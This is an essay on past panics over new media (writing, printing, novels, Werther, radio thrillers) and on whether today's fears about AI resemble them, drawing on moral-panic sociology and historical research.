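# Past Panics over New Media and Today's Fears about Advanced AI

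## What a media panic is, and what is being asked about AI

A media panic is a burst of public alarm about a new means of communication, or about its content, that goes well beyond the harm the medium does. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) traces such alarms from ancient Greece, where philosophers warned of the damage writing might do, through novels, radio, comic books, television and video games to social media. The idea of a media panic grew out of a broader one, moral panic, which sociologists developed around 1970 to describe how societies react to people they regard as deviant. Now that chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in wide use, many people add the fear of AI to the list, while others argue that it does not belong there. Calling a fear a "panic" commits a speaker to more than most people who use the word realise, which makes the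 argument hard to follow.

### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its modern sense in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose seaside disturbances in 1964 became a national scandal. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes the book's definition, in which a condition, episode, person or group comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. After a while it fades from view or gets worse. Some panics are remembered only in folklore, but others lead to new laws. Cohen called the people who take the blame "folk devils".

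Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a textbook whose first edition came out in 1994, turned the idea into a checklist of five criteria:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people portray those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the condemnation is broad and fairly uniform, at least within some sectors of society.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate how common the conduct is, or how dangerous.
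- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and can die away just as fast.

*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) treats Cohen's account and this checklist as separate models, one British and one American. Garland thinks the checklist leaves out Cohen's insight that people in a moral panic always see the conduct as a symptom of some larger decline. For example, after a run of teenage shootings in London in 2007, one opposition politician moved from gun crime to Britain's voter apathy, binge drinking, childhood allergies and shortage of organ donors.

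A society can panic about a real problem or an imaginary one. Garland describes the British scare of the early 1990s over satanic ritual abuse of children as entirely delusional, though people were still in prison because of it when he wrote. But sociologists have also applied the term to street robbery, which does injure people. Showing that people are panicking about AI would therefore not show that AI is safe.

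### Out of proportion to what?

An observer can check four of the five criteria while the alarm is still going on, by running polls, reading the newspapers and waiting to see how long the interest lasts. To check the fifth, disproportion, the observer has to compare the alarm with the harm, and so needs to know both. Anyone who calls the alarm a panic while the harm is still unknown is assuming, without having shown it, that the alarm is disproportionate.

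Critics have raised versions of this objection since the 1980s. P. J. Waddington made it in 1986 against a famous study of the British panic over mugging, and Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders argued in 2002 that the criterion has so many problems that it is nearly useless. Garland takes a middle position. He thinks researchers can more or less measure rates of conduct, damage and even the size of a risk, but he expects disagreement to persist over whether people are right to be morally appalled. He also points out that these arguments are hard to settle because they are often about the size of a potential threat.

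Goode (2008), who co-wrote the textbook, gives the fullest reply in *moral panics and disproportionality*. He argues that the critics contradict themselves: they say that nobody can compare concern with harm, yet they call the public's concern about LSD in the 1960s a reasonable response to the danger, which is a comparison. He then lists signs that an alarm is out of proportion to the danger: atrocity stories circulate and turn out to be false, rare bad outcomes are presented as typical, people use words like "plague", "scourge" and "unprecedented", and politicians propose suspending ordinary constitutional guarantees. He draws examples from the LSD scare. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam war. The next year *Science* published a study claiming that LSD damages chromosomes, and the press reported it widely.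 The detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention.

These clues are useful, but they work best in hindsight. Goode can say that the chromosome story was false because other scientists had checked it by then. His comparison between the uproar over "crack babies" and the relative quiet over the damage alcohol does to fetuses requires reasonably good figures for both drugs. The overheated vocabulary is even weaker evidence, since people facing a real emergency also say "unprecedented", and sometimes they are correct. When a harm lies in the future, the clues can show that the people raising the alarm are careless, but not that the harm won't happen.

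Two episodes in Garland's article show that an alarm's resemblance to a panic does little to establish whether it is exaggerated. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to write a book debunking the alarm over child pornography on the internet, but his research led him to conclude that the problem was substantial and that the public had neglected it. In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading scholars of moral panic declined to apply the term to the American reaction, although they noted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland thinks they declined mainly for an ethical reason, because they were reluctant to express scepticism amid so much grief, but also because nobody yet knew how large the danger was. Some years later, when more was known and feelings had cooled, other writers did call the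 reaction a panic.

Cohen later wrote about the opposite failure, when governments and publics refuse to react to something terrible, and called it denial. Garland observes that this branch of sociology has terms for overreaction and underreaction but no worked-out account of a proportionate reaction. Yet anyone who says "panic" is relying on some idea of what that would be, usually without stating it.

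### From folk devils to new media

*Social media and moral panics* points out that Cohen noticed how regularly societies fear what new media will do to the young. Its own list of earlier scares includes penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian serials), pinball machines, comic books and the violent home videos that the British press called "video nasties". The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner named this pattern media panic. In her version, the medium takes the place of the folk devil. The encyclopedia entry *Media panic* lists the features she identified: the media both start and spread the discussion, the tone is emotional, people judge the medium either good or bad, its opponents are louder than its supporters, and the worry centres on children. Oddly, the newspapers and broadcasters denouncing a medium have often been its competitors.

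Orben uses a broader term, "technology panic", for a time when the general population worries intensely about a particular technology. She is more interested in why the same argument keeps starting again from nothing than in whether each worry was right. She explains this repetition as a four-stage cycle, which she names after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever.

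The cycle begins with panic creation. A technology becomes popular enough to take up a noticeable share of children's time, as radio did in the 1930s and 1940s, and adults connect it with a problem they were already worried about. Orben attributes much of this to technological determinism, the belief that a society's technologies set the basic conditions for every part of its life and that new technologies are the most important cause of social change. People who hold this belief think society has very little influence on technology. In a 1990s study that Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

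In her account, determinism makes panics form quickly, because people who believe technology drives everything will blame the newest technology for whatever has lately gone wrong, as when writers blame social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Determinism produces utopians as readily as prophets of doom. Early commentators on the internet included plenty of both, and both assumed that the technology would affect everyone in the same way. Determinism also makes the fear hard to refute, because people who doubt the harm can always be told that the true effects will take more time to appear.

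The next stage is political outsourcing. Politicians benefit from a technology panic because opposing a large industry on behalf of children makes good headlines and is easier than addressing inequality or health care. They then hand the search for a solution to scientists, along with money and prestige, which give researchers their own reason to study the subject.

Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they treat each one as new. They start with a crude question, whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Over the years they learn to ask which children are harmed, by which content, and whether the technology causes children's troubles or troubled children seek it out. When the next technology arrives, they go back to the crude question. A researcher complained as early as 1951 that "we seem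 to go through the same stages" with every new concern.

In the last stage, no progress and a new panic, the evidence arrives too late to guide anyone. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, so much else in society depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The panic usually ends when a newer technology appears. The public and then politicians turn their attention to it, and most people forget the earlier research.

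Orben's cycle is a framework built from case histories, not a tally of which fears came true. It focuses on children, leisure time and the psychologists who study both. How far it applies beyond these subjects depends on which fear about AI is under discussion.

### Three families of fear

Fears about AI are more varied than fears about the radio or the novel. They fall roughly into three kinds, and a person can easily hold one while thinking another absurd.

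Some people fear harm to users' minds and morals. They worry that chatbots will flatter and mislead the people who confide in them, that children will grow attached to a machine, or that students who let software write their essays will never learn to reason. These are the kind of fears Orben studies. The worry about essays resembles the ancient complaint that writing would weaken the memory.

Others fear that AI will take over people's jobs, and that cheap machine-made text, pictures and video will leave the public unable to tell what is true. Complaints about floods of unreliable information are as old as the printing press, but the precedents for fears about employment come from factory machinery, which has a different history and offers different lessons. Such fears can also be well founded without being new. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* gives the example of criminals using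 deepfakes, realistic forgeries made with AI, for blackmail. AI makes the deception more convincing, but people already knew that blackmail was wrong.

The remaining family concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. These fears are usually about AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction at each step. They fit the media-panic model least well. Garland, following the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, separates moral panics, in which people disapprove of a threat to their values, from the fear of material hazards such as nuclear disaster or global warming. Loss of control looks more like the second kind of fear. But Garland warns against drawing the line too sharply, because alarm about a hazard often ends in condemnation of somebody's way of life, and people in the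 AI debate already cast others as villains. They also dispute who is raising the alarm, and some critics claim that the AI firms drive it themselves.

Technological determinism also means something different when applied to AI. Someone who says that television "made" children violent attributes to a machine what people did with it, and Orben is right to be suspicious. Someone who fears loss of control means literally that an AI system may act on its own. That could be wrong, but showing it would take evidence about how the systems behave, rather than a reminder that people used to be determinists about television.

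### Three questions about history

People who cite past panics when arguing about AI tend to make three claims at once: new technologies always frighten people, resistance always fails, and the frightened people were wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

History gives strong reason to expect such fears. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, was already describing radio as only the latest arrival to alarm parents, after the movies, the automobile, the telephone and the cheap paperback. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* suggests one reason. People have believed since at least the fifth century BCE that the young are in decline, and they look for something to blame. They tend to pick whatever is new, and hardly anybody now complains about the corrupting influence of the printing press.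 Alarm over AI was therefore to be expected whether or not AI is dangerous, so it is poor evidence of either danger or safety.

History predicts much less clearly that opposition will fail. Public worry about a medium usually fades, as Orben says, and the medium usually stays. But the demands made in moral panics in general have often been met. Garland credits the American panic over drugs with driving the growth of mass imprisonment. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe the "white slave" scare, which led Congress in 1910 to pass the Mann Act against transporting women across state lines for prostitution. By their account, nobody ever found a case of the alleged kidnappings that caused the scare, and the act was still law a century later. When opposition does fail, the opponents were not necessarily mistaken, and if Collingridge is right, they may simply have been too late.

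Does history predict that the fears are false? This is the question people most want the comparison to answer, and the one they most often answer with a conclusion that belongs to one of the other questions. Orben argues that evidence did not calm the public in any of the cases she reviews, from radio to social media. People moved on to the next technology. A fear that has faded may have been groundless, or the harm may have been real and become so ordinary that nobody remarks on it. Calling a past warning a false alarm implies that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted, and that claim needs evidence. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, drawing on the sociologist Barry Glassner, list the Y2K problem, the expectation that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, among exaggerated fears because the failures that occurred were minor and scattered. But a count of failures cannot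 distinguish a danger that never existed from one that programmers fixed in time.

Despite the pattern she describes, Orben expects truly harmful technologies to be invented eventually, if they haven't been already. She wants research on new technologies to become faster and less repetitive so that people can recognise the harmful ones early enough to curb them.

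## Writing, printing and novels: what was feared and what followed

Lists of technology panics often begin with Plato. Transformer's essay *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* compares today's critics of AI with the opponents of printing and of textile machinery. It counts Plato among those who gave the "dire warnings" that it says met every major advance in communications. Writing, printing and the novel are useful cases because they are old enough for their effects on people to have appeared. But finding out how many people feared them, and what those people feared, is harder than the lists suggest.

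### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue probably written in the early 300s BCE, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who presents his inventions, including arithmetic and astronomy, to King Thamus. Theuth recommends writing above all, saying it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that inventing an art is one skill and judging whether it will help or harm its users is another. He says Theuth's affection for his own invention has led him to claim the opposite of what it will do.

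Thamus fears that people who learn to write will become forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves instead of exercising their memories. He tells Theuth that writing is "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding", in the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts. He also expects pupils to read many things without a teacher. They will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant, which will make them hard to get along with.

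Socrates then adds his own complaint that written words, like figures in a painting, look alive but can't answer questions. They seem intelligent, yet a reader who wants to know what they mean gets the same answer every time. They also reach everyone, including people with no interest in the subject, and only their author can defend them against unfair attacks. Socrates prefers the living speech of a person who knows the subject, planted in the mind of a learner. He compares writing to a garden that flowers in eight days. A sensible farmer may plant one for fun, but he puts the seed he cares about in proper soil and waits eight months. Similarly, Socrates says, a wise man will write for amusement and to store up reminders for his old age.

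The complaint about memory came true at least in part. Few people now learn long poems or speeches by heart, since they can look them up. It is unclear whether this has weakened their memories. People can stop memorising speeches and still remember what they need to, and nobody tested the Athenians' memories before and after they learned to read. Psychologists now run experiments on cognitive offloading, the use of outside aids for mental work such as remembering, but they mostly compare people who can already read.

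In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Thamus complains that writing will make readers seem wise when they are not. This is true of some readers, but Thamus makes the much larger claim that it will be true of most, and the dialogue offers no way to check that.

Socrates' own complaint, that a text can't answer a reader's questions, was already true when Plato wrote it down, so it isn't really a prediction. It stayed true of every book for well over two thousand years, and readers got round the problem with teachers, commentaries and letters to the author. Chatbots are an odd exception because they do answer questions, although Socrates also wanted the answers to come from somebody who knew the subject.

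Thamus's biggest mistake is to consider only what writing does to the person who uses it, and not what a society can do once it keeps records that outlast the people who made them. Theuth, the inventor of writing in the story, doesn't mention this either, though in hindsight it looks like the main effect.

None of this amounts to a public panic, so it should not be counted as the first in a long line of failed ones. In the dialogue, Socrates speaks to one listener, who first teases him for making up stories about Egypt and then agrees with him. It describes no widespread worry among Athenians, and nobody in it proposes to ban or restrict writing. Of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria, concern is present, but there is no sign of consensus or of a sudden flare-up. Even "Plato feared writing" is too strong, because Plato gives the words to Socrates, who gives half of them to Thamus. Socrates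 taught by conversation and left no writings, so he had a professional attachment to speech, but Plato wrote dialogues all his life.

### Printing: the friar who wanted a ban

Sometime between August 1473 and December 1474, a Dominican friar named Filippo de Strata wrote a Latin polemic asking the Doge, the head of the Venetian republic, to ban printing altogether. Filippo copied and translated manuscripts at a small convent on Murano, an island in the Venetian lagoon. Venice had acquired its first press only in 1469, but printers there had already published 176 editions.

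*The war against printing*, an essay by the historian Alexander Lee in Engelsberg Ideas, sets out de Strata's case. De Strata argued that printers cared only about money, so they would sell whatever people wanted to buy, including the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus and a good deal of modern filth. He thought vice was bound to spread when books were so cheap. He also complained that competition made printers careless, and that people who could barely speak Italian would think themselves fit to teach Latin from their error-filled books. While Bibles were scarce and in Latin, ordinary people needed a priest to explain them, but printers were now selling crude Italian translations, and he feared that even the most ignorant might try to interpret God's word for themselves.

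He also believed that students absorb a text only by copying it out, according to *Litre de stampa son caliginose* (Delloso, 2015), a master's thesis that draws on three previously unknown texts in the friar's own hand. This argument has held up better than his others, and teachers who make students write their own essays rely on a similar idea.

De Strata also stood to lose from printing. He complained that printers guzzled wine while the Italian writer "lives like a beast in a stall", and Transformer points out that religious houses earned a great deal from handmade manuscripts. This is a good reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them, because a professional copyist with a motive to exaggerate the errors in printed books is also one of the few people likely to notice them.

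The Doge did not ban printing. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, a collection of historical documents, Venice left the trade almost uncontrolled until 1515, when the state gave Andrea Navagero the task of officially revising books. Even then, the main aim was to produce correct editions that would sell. Venice's first official response to the dangers of print therefore dealt mainly with the complaint about misprints rather than the one about Ovid, though the Senate sometimes banned or burned books for indecency.

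De Strata certainly sounded as if he were caught up in a media panic, but Delloso argues that his was the first hostile reaction to printing from any member of the Church, at a time when the Church's leading figures welcomed the invention. A bishop, Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, called printing a "holy art" in 1468. The Franciscan friar Bernardino da Feltre thought that God had shed so much light through print that people no longer had any excuse for sin. Humanist scholars worried about accuracy, and one of them, Niccolò Perotti, said in 1470 that the books in circulation were so bad that it would have been better never to have printed them. This was a quarrel among educated men, and the enthusiasts were at least as vocal as the critics. The enthusiasts' predictions should also be checked against what happened.

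Johannes Trithemius, a monastic reformer who became abbot of Sponheim in Germany in 1483 at the age of twenty-one, wrote in praise of scribes while presses were spreading across Europe. The blog Purple Motes reports that he also expanded his monastery's library from 40 books to 2,000, many of them printed. That makes him a weak example of an opponent of the press, though people sometimes cite him as one.

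### How the friar's predictions turned out

De Strata was right about the errors. About two years before de Strata began his address, Francesco Dal Pozzo published a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid in Bologna. Readers treasured it because it was the first printed edition, and neglected a far better one that appeared in Rome a few months later. So competition among printers did not automatically drive out bad texts, at least in the early years.

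He was too pessimistic about the scribes, or at least premature. Patrons kept commissioning manuscripts for decades, and printing was a risky business. Of the hundred or so printing houses that operated in Venice up to 1490, only ten survived to the end of the century. One Cretan scribe, Zacharias Callierges, became a printer and returned to copying manuscripts when his press failed.

The moral prediction is harder to judge because nobody has a measure of vice in Venice from before and after cheap editions of Ovid appeared, and Engelsberg Ideas leaves the question open. De Strata's argument about unqualified people presuming to be learned overlooked people like the Swiss scholar Thomas Platter, who wandered Europe penniless and began his formal schooling at eighteen. After learning Latin, Platter worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Hebrew and Greek from them,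 and eventually became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

De Strata's best prediction was about religion. In the following century the Protestant Reformation broke the unity of the western Church, and historians regard print as critical to its spread. As he had predicted, laypeople read the Bible in their own languages and drew their own conclusions. Whether this was a harm is disputed, since it was what Protestants wanted. The religious wars that followed were more clearly harmful. The Dutch city of Leiden lost a third of its population when Spanish forces besieged it in the 1570s. De Strata foresaw in his polemic that cheap scripture would weaken the clergy's hold on doctrine, but he predicted nothing on the scale of what followed.

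### What else printing did

For a long time economists found no effect of the printing press in national income or productivity figures. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) looked at cities instead. Between 1450 and 1500, printers set up presses in 205 European cities, and the price of books fell by two-thirds. Dittmar asked whether these cities later grew faster than cities without an early press. He used population as a sign of prosperity because there are no income records for individual cities and people moved to towns that offered good wages.

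His main comparison for the years 1500 to 1600 covers 495 cities, 135 of which had an early press. He controls for size, country, access to rivers and seas, political status and several other things that affect growth. The cities with presses grew by an extra 0.19 log points, so they ended the century about 21% larger than similar cities that had started at the same size. By 1800 the gap had reached 0.30 log points, or about 35%.

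In the unadjusted averages, the lead of cities with printing presses shrinks from 20 points by 1600 to 7 by 1800. These averages understate the advantage because printers tended to choose large cities, which generally grew slowly.

Dittmar offers two pieces of evidence that printers did not simply go where business was already booming. First, in the century before 1500, when most of the presses were not yet running, the cities that would adopt them were not growing faster than others by a statistically reliable margin. Second, the effect of printing on city growth was again very large when he estimated it using only each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg built his press there around 1450, few people elsewhere knew how it worked, and printers carried the technique outwards. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for a reason that had little to do with their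 prospects.

He attributes much of the growth to practical books on commerce. The first known printed mathematics text, from 1478, taught arithmetic to boys who hoped to become merchants. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494, and by 1550 printers had produced hundreds of manuals on accounts, interest and exchange. The pattern across cities fits this explanation. Ports with presses did extremely well, while an early press made only a small and statistically insignificant difference in inland cities.

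Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18% of city growth in the sixteenth century. This figure is less certain than the comparison behind it, because it assumes that printing cities did not grow at the expense of their neighbours. Dittmar defends the assumption, but deaths outnumbered births in these cities, so they grew by attracting migrants, some of whom might otherwise have gone to another town.

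Printing probably also contributed to executions for witchcraft. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. Belief in witches was far older, but in the fifteenth century theologians came to describe witches as members of an organised conspiracy with the devil. Earlier authorities had mostly seen them as village sorceresses and tolerated them. The new theory began before Gutenberg and at first circulated among a few churchmen. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch hunters, which combined the theory with practical instructions for investigating and convicting suspects. In it he approved of torture and hearsay evidence. Printers issued 28 editions by 1650, at a time when most books had one.

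*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) tested whether the handbook helped spread the trials. It followed 553 cities from 1400 to 1650 to see what predicted the year of a city's first witch trial. About a quarter of the cities held one. When the number of editions published in the previous ten years rose from about one to nearly three, the odds of a first trial in a given year rose by about 30%. Trials in neighbouring cities and good trading connections also raised the odds. Bad weather, which many scholars have blamed for setting off the search for scapegoats, made no difference.

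These results deserve caution. The odds of a first trial in any single year were small, so a 30% increase still leaves them small, and the researchers call the association modest. They expected cities near the places that printed the handbook to be more likely to start trials than cities far away, but they found no such difference. They explain that their data show where printers issued an edition but not how many copies they made or where the copies went, and that books travel. This is a fair explanation, but it leaves the evidence on the handbook resting on differences between periods, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. Other changes across Central Europe in the same decades could produce a similar pattern, and the researchers can control only for those they measured, such as religious wars.

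It is also possible that printers were supplying a demand that already existed. Doten-Snitker and her co-authors point out that only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those held none after 1489, which is hard to reconcile with local demand. They also cite documentary evidence that Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489 while considering charges against local residents, and that the authorities in Trier explicitly used it to justify and conduct trials in the early 1580s. Printing therefore seems likely to have contributed to the witch hunt, though nobody can say with confidence by how much.

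De Strata would not have looked for danger in a book like Kramer's. He feared what cheap books would do to girls and half-educated laymen, and he trusted the clergy to keep error away from them. But Kramer was a friar of de Strata's own order, his book carried a papal bull and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne, and the readers who did the damage were magistrates and priests. Bussi and his fellow enthusiasts expected cheap books to spread learning and virtue. The books did spread learning, but the enthusiasts said nothing of witch-hunting manuals or of the arithmetic primers that seem to have made the ports rich. Both sides considered what would happen if more people read the books they already knew, but much of what mattered came from kinds of book that hardly existed yet.

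### Reading mania

By the late eighteenth century, the worry had moved from what the masses might read to how much they were reading. German critics wrote of *Lesesucht*, an addiction to reading, and *Lesewut*, a reading mania. They feared that women and the young, especially, would neglect their duties, and that novels would overexcite their imaginations and leave them unfit for ordinary life.

Similar claims continued into the next century. *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (Feifer, 2018) quotes a doctor who in 1852 reported a case of somebody "incurably insane from reading novels". Feifer, who hosted a podcast about old fears of new inventions, says such warnings were meant to limit women's access to the world. They may well have had that effect, but he offers no evidence of what the doctors intended. The medical claim was also weak, because a doctor who meets a disturbed patient who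 reads many novels can't tell whether the reading caused the trouble, relieved it or had nothing to do with it.

Novels are now so respectable that schools assign them and parents complain that children don't read enough of them. The fear that reading mania would lead to insanity was surely a false alarm. The complaint about neglected duties was too vague to be right or wrong. Some people do spend time on novels that they owe to something else, but whether this is a social problem or harmless enjoyment depends on who is describing it.

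### Werther

One charge against novels, that young readers would copy a hero's suicide, was specific enough to test. In 1774 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, in which the hero kills himself over a woman he cannot have. It was an enormous success, and readers began to copy the hero's clothes. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide* describes how religious institutions denounced the book for glorifying suicide, and how Leipzig, where it was published, banned the Werther costume a year later. The Churches had less money at stake than de Strata, but they taught that suicide was a grave sin, and the bestseller portrayed a suicide sympathetically.

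Some readers of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* probably did imitate its hero's suicide. Goethe wrote in 1814 that friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality, and that what happened at first among a few later took place among the general public. But he was recalling events from forty years earlier and writing about his own book. Researchers who have searched the records, including German, Austrian and Swiss newspaper archives, have found individual suicides that people at the time connected with the novel, but no convincing evidence of an epidemic.

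The surviving cases could hardly show that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* increased the number of suicides. People recorded them haphazardly, often because someone had noticed the book among a dead man's possessions. Many young men owned the novel, then the most fashionable in Europe, so some who would have killed themselves anyway must have owned it too. Showing an increase would have required reliable counts of suicides from before and after the book appeared in 1774, in places where people read it and in places where they did not. Neither the critics nor Goethe's defenders had such figures.

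Two centuries later, researchers began to collect such figures for newspapers and television. Since the 1970s they have called a rise in suicides after media coverage the "Werther effect", the best-known name for the phenomenon, although the Werther case itself may not be an example of it.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that had counted suicides before and after media reports, over periods of up to two months. Its main results came from the 20 studies with the lower risk of bias, out of 31 usable ones. After reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, the number of suicides in the general population rose by 13%, with a margin of error from 8% to 18%. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. For general coverage of suicide, each additional article was associated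 with a change of 0.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The finding on general coverage rests on only five studies, most of which followed up for just a day or so, so some kinds of ordinary reporting may still do harm. The evidence on celebrities is stronger, with 14 studies and a typical follow-up of four weeks, but the results varied considerably between studies, and there were signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive findings. Counts for a whole population also can't show that the people who died had seen the coverage. Even so, the rise after a famous person's death, and the larger rise in deaths by the method the press had described, are what one would expect if some people were imitating what they had read.

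This gives some support to Goethe's critics, who were right that a story about a suicide can lead to others. But all the reports in the analysis concerned real deaths, and Werther was an invented character. A review of 34 studies of suicide in films, television, music and plays found the evidence that fiction causes suicidal behaviour less clear than the evidence on news. We can't tell from these studies how a novel affected German readers in the 1770s.

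Modern research has also changed the proposed remedies, from bans like Leipzig's on the Werther costume to guidelines for journalists. Those published by the World Health Organization and suicide prevention groups ask journalists to leave out the method, avoid romanticising the death or covering it repeatedly, and tell readers where to get help. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues consider such guidelines the best measure available for whole populations, though journalists in several countries have objected that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they report.

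## Radio, comics and television: what was feared and what research found

Twentieth-century critics of new media could cite research, unlike the people who had blamed *Werther* for suicides. Pediatricians, psychiatrists and psychologists began to examine the children who were supposedly in danger, and parents, editors and politicians quoted the results. But the research on radio and comics seldom helped to separate real harms from imaginary ones, because most of it could not distinguish the effects of a medium from existing differences between the children who used it and those who didn't. The most serious harms of broadcasting also had little to do with children's programmes.

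### Radio thrillers

American stations began broadcasting to the public in the autumn of 1920. According to Orben, Americans owned 1.5 million radios by 1923, 17 million by 1932 and 44 million by 1940. Her figure of 6,000 for 1922 is probably too low, since it would mean a 250-fold increase in one year. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and the children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. They especially liked crime and adventure serials such as *Buck Rogers*.

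Many parents hated these programmes. In 1933 the American periodical Education by Radio printed a report from someone whose friends were "perfectly frantic" because the serials had made their children afraid of the dark and of rough male voices. One mother said hers had developed "a feeling of evil in the world". Two years later Sidonie Gruenberg, the child-study expert who had noticed that radio was only the latest invention to alarm parents, quoted a mother who used almost the same words but included herself among the frantic parents. The two accounts are probably one complaint, slightly altered in the retelling, and a historian could easily count it twice. The 1933 report also mentions a few parents who liked radio, one of whom thought it "all to the good".

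Gruenberg's (1935) essay in *Radio The Fifth Estate*, in which the mother appears, is calmer than later quotations from it suggest. Gruenberg wrote that parents were more helpless against radio "in some respects", because they could not lock it out of the house, whereas Orben presents her as saying that radio was worse than any earlier medium. She thought parents' grievances were mostly justified, but she found a good deal of hysteria in the criticism. A teacher complained that *Buck Rogers*, which is set in the twenty-fifth century, was "inaccurate". When Gruenberg asked mothers what was wrong with a programme, they tended to say that they didn't like it.

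Gruenberg herself objected that some programmes played recklessly with children's fears, and she saw no excuse for telling children that they had a duty to help sell the sponsor's products. But she doubted that radio caused all the trouble people blamed on it. One mother had forbidden her twelve-year-old son to turn on the radio before dinner, then discovered that he listened every day and turned it off just before she got home. Gruenberg suspected that he disobeyed his mother about other things too. If a child really could not stop listening, she thought, the parents should look for an underlying problem before imposing harsher rules.

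Gruenberg also said that pointing to earlier scares did not make parents' anxieties less valid. She wanted some perspective, and she wanted research, because the available facts came from informal surveys by parents' organisations. In these surveys, about 40 per cent of children listened for half an hour or more a day. Mothers described 12 or 13 per cent as radio "fans", but the label depended more on the mother than on how much the child listened, and many children not called fans spent more time at the radio than those who were.

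Mary Preston, a pediatrician in San Francisco, studied 120 boys and 80 girls between the ages of 6 and 16 for *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (1941). She explained that she began the work because the terror that films and radio programmes inspired in children had startled her many times. Each child answered an "emotional inventory", a set of questions designed to detect maladjustment, and a parent supplied a full history. Orben reports that Preston concluded more than half the children were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, which they consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who took in more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health.

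This kind of comparison cannot show that the dramas caused the harm. Anxious children may seek out frightening stories, and children whose parents don't enforce a bedtime may both listen to more radio and sleep less. Preston's definition of addiction is also doubtful, because she describes all 200 children as physically and mentally normal. If more than half of them qualify as severe addicts, the definition probably covers ordinary enthusiasm.

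Researchers already knew about the first problem. Almost a decade earlier, *Measuring the Influence of Motion-Picture Attendance on Conduct and Attitudes* had compared children who went to the cinema very often with children who rarely went. It found about a hundred reliable or nearly reliable differences and grouped them into 37 tendencies. The frequent cinema-goers came out worse on almost all of them. But the study concluded that only four tendencies could be traced directly to the films, and that 24 might be due at least partly to differences in the kind of child who went often. Preston's findings about heavy listeners may likewise partly reflect the kind of child who listened a lot.

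Measuring children's bodies instead of asking about their feelings did not establish whether radio harmed them either. John James DeBoer, whose work Time described in *Measured Thrills*, questioned 738 schoolchildren and had observers watch 486 of them or their classmates as they listened. He connected 148 to a modified lie detector that recorded their breathing, pulse, blood pressure and the electrical resistance of their skin. He found that radio drama often produced violent physical reactions. This confirmed that the thrillers excited children, but a racing pulse during a story is not an injury, and the children had presumably tuned in for the excitement.

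### What the experts thought

The views of experts as a group on radio are surprisingly hard to establish. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed popular and scientific periodicals from the 1930s and 1940s and found that expert opinion in the popular press mostly held that crime and adventure programmes were harmless to most listeners and perhaps even good for them. The experts relied heavily on psychoanalysis, including the idea of catharsis, that people get rid of violent feelings by experiencing violence at second hand.

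By contrast, Time's *Crime Reporter* covered a speech by Wayne Coy, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. He described a survey of more than 300 pediatricians, sociologists, psychologists and neuropsychiatrists. Ninety per cent of them thought crime programmes had a bad psychological effect on children, and 93% said the same of thrillers and programmes that ended in suspense.

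The experts whom magazines liked to quote may have differed from those who answered the survey, but both groups were giving opinions. Dennis found little research to support the reassuring view, and a poll of 300 professionals is evidence only of what they believed about children.

Some people judged the effects of violent stories on children from very little evidence. In *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*, Dr Martin, the director of the Australian Institute of Psychology, said that bloodthirsty serials did not do "the slightest harm to the average healthy youngster". His evidence was that he had grown up reading cheap adventure stories. *Thrillers Ruin Children's Teeth* (Otago Daily Times, 1950) reported a Melbourne dentist's theory that growing teeth depend on the nervous system, which crime stories, late nights and glaring electric lights upset.

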